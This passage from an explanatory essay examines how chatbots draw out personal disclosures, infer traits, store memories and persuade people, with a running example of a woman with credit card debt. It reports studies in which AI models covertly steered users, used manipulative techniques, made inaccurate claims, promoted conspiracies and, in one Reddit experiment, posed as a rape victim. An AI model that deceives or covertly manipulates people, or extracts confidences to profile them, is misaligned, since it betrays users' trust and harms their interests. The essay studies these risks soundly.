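People disclosed more in the trial mostly because the chatbots asked them to. The benign chatbots were also machines, but people told them almost nothing personal in a short conversation. With a few added sentences of instructions, chatbots got more than 90% of people to disclose something. Direct questions also explained the extra disclosure in Schouten's experiment with pairs of people.

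How a chatbot asks also matters, but it affected people's honesty and comfort more than how much they disclosed. A sympathetic chatbot got fewer details than a blunt one, and far fewer complaints. A sympathetic human could have had the same effect, so this may not be a benefit of having a machine as the listener. In the earlier experiments that compared the two, participants generally disclosed about as much to a person as to a chatbot.

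People are probably only slightly more willing to tell a machine than a person facts such as their age or occupation. The gap is likely to be larger for things they are ashamed of, where the survey research found the biggest differences, but neither the trial nor the games tested this.

Much of what people tell chatbots in everyday life comes from neither source. The woman with the credit card debts mentioned them because she wanted help with a budget, and an accurate budget has to include them. The chatbot didn't ask about them, and she may not have thought about who was listening. A chatbot designed to draw out personal information could then have asked what she earns, who employs her and whether her husband knows about the debts. She might have answered all three questions, since each would sound relevant to the budget.

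The questions are also the easiest part for someone else to change. Zhan and colleagues built their chatbots with only written instructions and freely available models. The smaller model can run on some mobile devices. Several online platforms also let anyone create a chatbot by writing instructions and then publish it, and by the time of the trial OpenAI's store alone had more than three million chatbots.

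## How a conversation becomes a profile

When the woman with the credit card debts finishes her budget conversation, the system has a transcript but not yet a profile. Four steps lead from her message to a tailored reply. She states something, the model infers more, a memory feature stores part of this, and the system retrieves some of the stored information when writing a later reply. Each step can lose information or introduce errors.

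### One budget in four steps

Suppose she mentions her £14,000 of card debt and her lack of sleep, and also asks for two versions of the budget, one without the card payments.

1. Stated: the transcript contains the size of the debt, the hours of sleep and the request for two budgets.
2. Inferred: the model concludes that the debt keeps her awake, and that the second budget is for a husband who doesn't know about it. The first conclusion is plausible. The second is a guess, since she may only want to see what life would be like once she has paid off the cards.
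3. Stored: the memory feature writes a note that the user is losing sleep over £14,000 of card debt and hiding it from her husband. The guess now reads like a fact, and the request behind it has gone.
4. Retrieved: three weeks later she asks how to get through an early shift on so little sleep. The system searches its notes, finds a match on "sleep", and adds the note to the text that the model processes before replying.

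Her second question had nothing to do with money. The search retrieved her debt only because the note linked it to her sleep. If the system had stored two separate notes, the same search might have found the one about sleep and missed the one about debt.

### What users state, and what a model can guess

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model flagged 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. That is probably too high, because the model was told to assume that whatever users asked about concerned themselves. Of the flagged messages, 25% were about work or education, 12% about mood or personality and 6% about money. Only 1.5% were about age and 0.3% about gender. People seldom state their age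 or gender, so anyone who wants to know them has to infer them.

Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could do this accurately with public Reddit profiles. Zaman and Garimella tested it on private conversations. They removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model, to guess the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users. They scored the guesses with a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of guesses for a category that are right with the share of people in that category the model correctly identifies.

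| Weighted F1 | Always guess the commonest answer | Conventional statistical model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country is strong, but Portuguese identifies most Brazilians, and local slang or currencies could still identify other users. For age, the language model did barely better than the conventional one and correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

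The model identified users' gender correctly about 76% of the time, but always guessing "male" would have been right 66% of the time, since that was the share of men among the users. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women. In its explanations, it treated questions about programming or finance as signs that a user was a man. When it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases, often citing good English or technical skill. The model easily profiles users who fit these stereotypes but tends to get others wrong.

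Hit rates are even less informative for rare traits. Suppose 5% of users are hiding a debt. A program that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but finds none of them. Another program flags 80% of the people with hidden debts and 10% of everyone else. It is right only 89.5% of the time, and about 70% of the people it flags have no hidden debt. Its profiles can still be worth money to a lender, because advertising to the flagged group reaches people with hidden debts about six times as often as advertising at random.

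### Personality

Psychologists usually measure personality with questionnaires on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To test a model, researchers calculate the correlation (*r*) between its estimates of these traits and people's questionnaire answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Peters and Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer people's personality from their Facebook status updates. The estimates correlated at around 0.3 with people's self-reported traits. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) classes correlations of this size as weak to moderate. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) then tested live conversation with a GPT-4 chatbot. As with personal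 details, the chatbot did much better when it was instructed to draw out the information, with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.22 in more natural conversation and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant.

Later tests on real speech began with poor results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which American adults talked about recent events in their lives. No model's estimates of a Big Five trait correlated with people's own answers above 0.25. In most conditions, over 70% of the estimates fell within one point of the person's own answer on a five-point scale, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because a guess of 3 is within one point of every answer except 1 and 5. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, never reached 0.1 for the five traits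 in the main comparison.

The 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues used the same 518 interviews. GPT-5 mini did no better when simply asked for scores; its highest correlation was 0.16. After further training on interviews paired with questionnaire scores, GPT-4.1 mini reached correlations of 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but it still could not predict openness.

The two high figures come from a single test group of about 104 people and may not replicate. The people interviewed were also a mix of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, injured adults, first-year students and other volunteers, and the questions differed between these groups. If firefighters tend to rate themselves as more conscientious than students do, a model could score well just by recognizing firefighters. With a simpler method the team also tried, the average correlation did not improve as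 the number of training interviews rose from 82 to 414, which is odd if the method was learning to detect individual personality.

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, got better results without any special training. They gave seven commercial models people's spoken streams of thought or daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as other people's ratings typically do, or better, and averaging the seven models' scores gave the closest match. The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what's on your mind*, suggests that AI may understand you better than your family does, but adds further down that the study did not test this. Free-flowing thoughts may also reveal more than answers to set questions, and much more than a practical request, such as for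 help with a spreadsheet.

The most relevant evidence for ordinary chatbot use comes from Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*. They collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort each person into one of three levels on each personality trait. The model beat the baseline in several cases but not all. The clearest gain was for extraversion, where accuracy on conversations about relationships and personal reflection was 44% better than the baseline. This is a relative gain, so if the baseline were one in three, the model would be right 48% of the time. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a top accuracy of 61% for the same study but gives no baseline, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

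Most of these tests used small or older models, and the best current ones may do better. The evidence so far suggests that a chatbot's owner could sort a large number of users roughly by personality, but would often misjudge individual users.

### What ChatGPT's memory kept

Until 2026, ChatGPT's memory worked mainly by saving short notes that users could read and delete. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. In conversations that produced any notes, about 9% of users' messages triggered one.

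The team found a request to remember something in only 4% of cases. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, but it was trained not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user requested it. Yet 35% of the participants had health information in their notes. About half of the notes described something psychological, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions. The team judged 84% of the notes to be directly grounded in what the user had said. The other 16% went further or had a weaker basis.

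*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026) compared health information in conversations with health information in memory. The data were 179,057 conversations from the same 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and 7,051 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 766 of those people. A language model gave each conversation and note a category and a privacy risk score from 1 to 5. The two researchers checked 200 cases by hand and judged the model right in 94% of them.

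| | Conversations | Memory notes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as containing health information | 21.3% | 41.1% |
| Scored above "no risk" | About 21% | 18.3% |
| High or extreme risk | 3.62% | 3.63% |
| Symptoms, as a share of health items | 16.0% | 4.3% |
| Stigmatized conditions, as a share of health items | 8.1% | 4.7% |

The first row suggests that memory concentrates health information, but the second does not. The study defines a score of 1 as containing no personal health data, yet at least 1,608 notes had both that score and a health label. Most of the health notes recorded age, gender or occupation, which the model was supposed to count only when the user gave them as background to a medical question. A reader often can't tell from the note alone why the user gave these details, and the model may have had the same difficulty.

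Zaman and Hoque conclude that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses, but their figures don't support this. High-risk diagnoses make up the same share of memory as of the conversations, and symptoms and stigmatized conditions make up a smaller share. The conversation figures may also be too high, because the model had instructions to treat any symptom or drug as the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so a pharmacy student's revision questions could count as her medical history.

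Their examples do show a different problem, in which a passing complaint becomes a lasting description. In one, with identifying details changed, a question about a cough became a note that the user has a persistent dry cough and an evening fever. The note would be out of date once the user recovered. Over 95% of the notes followed messages with no detected request to save anything, which is close to Dash and colleagues' figure. However, both teams searched for phrases such as "remember this" and could have missed less direct requests.

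### Which notes come back

Stored material affects a reply only if the system includes it in the model's input. The system can add every note each time while there are few of them, but with a longer history it has to select what to include. The research tool in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) searched up to 100 of a user's recent ChatGPT conversations, ranking them by how many words they shared with the current topic and how recent they were.

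How quickly the ranking discounts old notes can determine whether a confession comes up again, and the woman would have no way of knowing that this setting existed. Suppose the note about debt and sleep scores 6 for its match with her question and is 21 days old, while a note about her new working hours scores 4 and is 2 days old. If scores halve every 14 days, the debt note falls to 2.1 and the newer note ranks higher with 3.6. If they halve every 60 days, the debt note ranks higher, with 4.7 to the newer note's 3.9.

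OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to a system it calls "dreaming", in which a background process combines many conversations into one picture of the user. According to Zaman and Hoque, by September 2026 users saw a summary by default instead of the individual notes, though they could switch back. Their findings describe the older system. The newer one is harder to audit because users' data exports no longer seem to include the notes.

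### Knowing a person and knowing what will move her

A seller with a correct profile of a customer's traits still has to estimate how the customer would respond to one message compared with another. Knowing a trait helps with this only if people who have it respond differently from people who don't.

Suppose half of a lender's prospects are anxious and half are calm. A table of interest rates persuades 10% of either group. A frightening message persuades 15% of the anxious people and 8% of the calm ones. If the lender has no profiles, its best choice is to frighten everyone, which persuades 11.5%. If it knows exactly who is anxious, it can send each group the better message and persuade 12.5%. Now suppose its profiles are right 70% of the time. Among the people it has labelled calm, 30% are really anxious, so the frightening message persuades:

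0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 8% = 10.1%

That is still better than the table's 10%. The lender should therefore send everyone the frightening message, as it would have done without profiles, which shows that a profile can be far better than chance without changing any decisions.

In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a system that predicts, from a person's earlier Reddit posts, whether a given comment will change their mind. The comments came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and publicly mark the comments that changed their minds.

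The first model read the opinion and wrote a question about its author, such as whether she puts individual autonomy above collective benefit in healthcare. A search then found the earlier posts that best matched the question, and a second model condensed them into a short profile. A third model used the profile to make the prediction. The team trained the first two models by rewarding questions and profiles that led to correct predictions, so the profiles contained whatever helped the third model predict correctly.

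With Llama 3.3 70B making the predictions, adding history raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.47, but raised AUC only from 0.65 to 0.68. AUC is the chance that the system ranks a successful comment above an unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 can rise because a model predicts success more often, a problem AUC avoids. With GPT-4o mini, adding history lowered AUC slightly, from 0.64 to 0.63.

Profiles based on demographics did worse than the trained ones, and general summaries of a person's history sometimes did worse than no history. Earlier posts on the same topic were not especially useful either. The posts that helped also differed almost completely across the three prediction models. If the posts had revealed a stable weakness in their author, the results should have been more similar across models. The system may have learned only partly what persuades each person, and partly which text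 improves each model's predictions.

People on this forum have also asked strangers to change their minds, and they write for the public. Private confessions might be more revealing, but nobody in this study confided in a chatbot. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) found higher persuasion scores when models had a user's profile, but the users were simulated and another model scored the persuasion.

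### What confiding adds to existing data

Advertisers and social networks built profiles long before chatbots had memory, so the question for influence is how much a conversation adds. Zaman and Garimella also obtained Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants and repeated the guesses with each source.

| Weighted F1 | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
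|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

ChatGPT scored highest on three attributes, and search history scored highest on the other three. Many of the gaps are small for a group of 212 people. The gender scores are less impressive than they look, because 174 of the 212 were men, and always guessing "male" would score about 0.74. Zaman and Garimella compared the sources but did not combine them, so their results can't show how much ChatGPT would add for a company that already has someone's searches.

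Social media posts give similarly modest results for personality. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, estimates from two years of Facebook activity correlated with self-reports at 0.18 to 0.31, even after correcting for errors in the questionnaire.

For broad traits, conversations seem to be about as good a source as the others. They probably add more by revealing particular facts and the reasons behind them, which none of these studies measured. A lender can often learn what the woman owes from her credit file, but not that she lies awake over it or that she wanted a budget with the card payments left out. Her search history might show this if she had ever typed "how to hide debt from husband", but a search engine would have only those few words, while the chatbot has her account of the problem and can ask her about it.

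## How persuasive conversational AI is without personal data

A chatbot that knew nothing about the woman with the credit card debts might still talk her into the loan. Her disclosures increase its influence only if they make it more persuasive than it would be without them. In most experiments that measure this baseline, researchers gave the chatbot no information about the participants in advance. It could still read what they typed, so even these conversations included a little disclosure.

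### The standard experiment

In most research on AI persuasion, participants rate their opinion, are randomly assigned to a persuasive chatbot or a control group, and then rate their opinion again. The control group is necessary because people often change their rating for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as having thought about the question for longer. The first rating makes the estimate of the chatbot's effect more precise and shows whether the chatbot won over opponents or only encouraged people who already agreed.

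Hackenburg and colleagues used this procedure in 2025 to test 19 language models on 707 British political issues, collecting 76,977 responses. The paper originally called these responses "participants", but many people took part more than once, and Simon puts the number of people at more than 42,000. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

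The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. Some people instead read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation moved opinion by 2.9 points more than the written message for GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points more for GPT-4.5 (52% more), which implies that the messages alone moved it by about 7 points. A campaigner could therefore get roughly two-thirds of the effect by printing the argument on a leaflet, provided that people read it as carefully as paid participants do.

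A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so an initial change of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

Larger models were more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from general text, could make a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were apparently the same size, but that OpenAI had post-trained differently, were 3.5 points apart.

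Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with one of the GPT-4o versions. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Giving a model information about the user added less than half a point on average.

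The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. Telling it to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Knowing someone well should help most with these techniques, so their poor results are some evidence against the argument that disclosure makes AI more persuasive. However, most of the models knew almost nothing about the people they were talking to.

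The more checkable claims a chatbot made, the more persuasive it tended to be. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

An automated fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, judged 81% of the claims accurate. But the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims made by that combination were inaccurate.

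The false claims were probably a by-product. When the team told a large model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims may have appeared because a model told to produce fact after fact runs out of accurate ones.

Chatbots can also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards. An instruction to give only accurate information made the models far worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to try. A later correction could also reverse the damage.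 The way a company trains and instructs its model may therefore protect users more than their own ability to spot falsehoods.

### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were typing to a person or an AI.

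AI moved opinion on policy issues by about 14 points, and the debaters moved it by about 8. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI. No individual human did better than the AI average.

The difference could have come from better arguments or from more of them, since an AI can send a page of text in under a second. To test this, the researchers limited some of the AI models to human speed and length by delaying each reply by about a minute and a half and telling the models to keep messages to about 50 words. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers adjusted it every day until the average length matched the debaters'. They also gave some debaters a coaching tool for practising against the AI, reviewing their results and seeing what the AI would have written at important moments.

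| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The coached debaters and the restricted AI tied in persuasiveness. The restrictions cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. The restricted AI still moved opinion by roughly 10 points.

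The researchers restricted speed and length together, so the test can't show which mattered more. They also didn't vary the number of claims separately from everything else, so its role is less certain than the effect of the restrictions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that more claims could persuade because each adds a little, because a long list looks like a strong case, or because one claim is more likely to appeal to the particular listener. The last possibility matters most for disclosure. A chatbot that can offer 37 arguments doesn't need to know beforehand which will work, so volume could partly replace personal knowledge.

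Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

The contest suited AI in some ways. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, type while waiting for a reply, or use their voices or faces. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. The woman's sister would be slower than a chatbot and know fewer facts about loans, but her advice might influence the woman more.

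An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found no difference between AI and human persuaders. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was *g* = 0.02 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), where *g* is *d* corrected for small samples. This figure measures only AI's lead over humans, so it doesn't show that AI had no effect.

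The newer experiments' results probably differ from the review's because they tested something else. Seven of the review's 12 comparisons used a single written message, which gives a fast writer little advantage, and five of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. When Hölbling and colleagues considered format, topic and model together, AI did considerably better in conversation than in single messages. But that analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and they warn that it may fit chance patterns in the data. Their review provides good evidence that older models matched people at writing short messages, but little about current models in conversation.

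### From opinions to actions

A lender cares more about whether the woman takes a consolidation loan than whether she thinks well of them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, researchers from the AI Security Institute and several universities asked 14,779 British adults to support real causes, such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A petition signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates.

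A conversation with a persuasive chatbot increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which compared eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies worked best, adding 23.7 points. These strategies included appealing to emotion, planning exactly when and how to act, and building up from small commitments.

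The set-ups that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. This evidence is limited, because the first experiment compared only 15 set-ups and the second only eight. By a standard calculation, the first result is compatible with any true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5. Still, we can't assume that a technique that barely changes opinions will also barely change behaviour.

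Opinions changed most among people who didn't already support the cause, while signing increased most among those who did. The woman may resemble the supporters. If she already partly wants a loan that would simplify her debts, a chatbot wouldn't need to change her mind to get her to apply tonight.

In the fourth of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation per participant by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, but most of its lead came from larger gifts.

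The amounts were tiny, and the researchers had given people the money a few minutes earlier. Signing a petition also takes little effort. These experiments show that AI can get people to do easy things, but a £14,000 loan is a different kind of decision, and she would have days to reconsider it.

### Instructions to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to distinguish manipulation from persuasion in general. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, always had a covert goal of steering the person towards one option. In one condition, the researchers instructed it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they specified no method but told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

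The control group turned over cards with information that also favoured one side, so the studies measured what a conversation adds beyond slanted reading material. The 2025 comparisons with static messages did the same. Afterwards, participants could commit to a choice, first in principle and then with money.

The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it could change both beliefs and behaviour. But using them more often did not consistently make it more successful, so a company that counts manipulative phrases in its chatbot's replies may learn little about how much the chatbot influences people. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm from the process from harm from the outcome, and by that distinction the phrases can wrong someone even if they fail.

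Results also differed between the three subjects and between the three countries, so the findings should be applied to the woman's case with caution. Most of the large experiments concern British politics, and advice about a loan may be easier or harder to resist than an argument about policy. Ethical rules also forbid researchers from causing people serious harm, so no experiment of this kind can show how someone responds when a chatbot exploits a real fear and her savings are at stake.

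### Outside the laboratory

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot. A campaign has to find people who will do so without pay. David Rand, a senior author of the 2025 experiments, calls this a high bar, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

Suppose a chatbot moves opinion by 10 points among the people who use it, but only 2% of voters agree to talk to it. Average opinion would move by 0.2 points. An advertisement that moves opinion by half a point and reaches 60% of voters would move the average by 0.3 points. Including the cost of reaching people also shrinks AI's price advantage to a saving that is useful for campaigns but not revolutionary. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

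Large immediate effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their 2026 paper, typically ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months. Fading matters less when a single decision is enough, such as signing a loan agreement, because the person is still bound by it after the effect fades.

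Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and they are not. Linch (2026) reaches a milder conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include winning attention and building relationships, and guesses that AI is better at it overall than a typical person but worse than a typical professional. Linch bases this guess more on AI's apparently limited effects in the world than on lab experiments.

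However, the absence of visible effects is only moderate evidence. In October 2026, American campaigns were still experimenting with AI text messages, mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. An effect that fades to 2 points among the few people who reply would be almost impossible to detect in an election result.

Experiments may also understate how persuasive the models can be. Linch describes a test in which OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments in the style of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and they ranked at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o on the forum itself, where it ranked at about the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. It posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Ethics boards would normally forbid this deception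 in an experiment, but fraudsters could still use it. The two rankings measure different things, though, and people on that forum have asked for arguments, so the result doesn't resolve the objection about attention.

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from a field experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally over eight weeks. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

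Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Kalla equates these effects to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, 0.36 would be 9 points. The open conversation was about as effective as those in earlier experiments. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

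This is strong evidence against the fear that a popular assistant could covertly change a country's politics by slanting its everyday answers, at least on a single policy over two months. But the small average effect depends on both how often the policy came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. Most people have little reason to ask a chatbot about economic policy, while someone who owes £14,000 has a reason to ask about money every week. The woman raised the subject herself and wanted advice, so a recommendation would come in a conversation more like Kalla's open one than the stealthy one.

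## How much personal information adds to persuasion

Whether the woman with the credit card debts gave a chatbot more influence over her by confiding in it depends on the size of a difference:

gain from personal information = effect of a system that has the information − effect of the same system without it

To estimate how much personal information adds to persuasion, researchers randomly choose which participants' details the system receives, and keep the model, the topic and the position it argues for the same in both groups. Several well-known results come from other comparisons.

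### Comparisons that measure something else

In 2025, Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in which people debated controversial issues online. According to Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, GPT-4 out-persuaded human debaters in roughly two-thirds of cases when it had demographic details about its opponent. That sounds like evidence for the power of personal data, but the AI's lead over the humans has two parts:

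personalized AI − human = (personalized AI − plain AI) + (plain AI − human)

Suppose a human moves opinion by 7 points, an AI with no personal information by 13, and the same AI with a personal profile by 13.5. The personalized AI moves opinion 6.5 points more than the human does, but the profile accounts for only half a point of that difference.

Meguellati and colleagues' first experiment has a similar limit. They showed 400 people advertisements tailored to readers high in openness or neuroticism, some written by an AI and some by human experts. People with the matching trait preferred the AI and human advertisements about equally (51.1% against 48.9%). Both kinds were personalized, so the result shows that AI can tailor an advertisement about as well as an expert, but not whether tailoring helps.

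Other experiments personalize every persuasive conversation. Costello and colleagues (2024) reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% with chatbot conversations, but *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) points out that all of those conversations drew on personal information. The results therefore don't show how well a standard rebuttal would have worked.

Yazan and colleagues also describe four experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, chatbots tailored their answers to participants' stated preferences, and personalization ranked as the most effective strategy in an after-the-fact analysis. In such an analysis, personalization can appear effective because of something else, such as a participant's willingness to talk. The fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot did not personalize, and the difference in persuasion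 between the groups was not significant.

### Half a point in the largest test

The best estimate of the gain comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on British political issues. They gave models personal information in three ways:

- **In the instructions.** The model received the participant's starting opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a short text in which the participant had explained it.
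- **In training.** The team trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal details. These were the starting opinion, the explanation and nine further items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and how much the issue mattered to the person.
- **In choosing replies.** The separate model that picked the most promising draft reply saw the same details for a random half of participants.

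Across all methods and studies, personalization added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any study. For comparison, a model with only a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points:

0.43 ÷ 8.34 ≈ 0.05

Personal information therefore added about a twentieth of the persuasive effect the model achieved with that simple instruction. Even at the top of the interval, 0.64, it added only about a thirteenth. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added more than five times as much as personalization did.

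The gain is small but probably real, since the interval excludes zero. It includes only the effect of information the model had in advance, on top of whatever people typed during the conversation.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from personalizing messages. They ran two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message written by GPT-4, while others read one it had tailored to them using details such as their religion, income, occupation, home city and party. The researchers told GPT-4 not to mention these details openly. The persuasive messages and conversations they tested mostly moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and the personalized message did about as well as the generic one.

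However, these experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. A gain of that size would have made a typical message 40% to 60% more effective. The results are evidence against a large benefit from demographic targeting, but the experiments could easily have missed a benefit of 0.43 points.

### Where researchers found more

Matz and colleagues reported better results for personalization in 2024, when they had ChatGPT write marketing, political and health messages to match readers' psychological profiles. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated the matched messages as more persuasive than unpersonalized ones and were willing to pay or donate more. The ratings are weaker evidence than the willingness to pay or donate, because someone can rate a message highly without acting on it.

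The experiment most relevant to the woman is about finance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real, but their names were hidden, and they were chosen so that any order was defensible. GPT-5.4 then argued for one of the six possible orders, assigned regardless of the participant's own choice. Afterwards, participants could rank the companies again.

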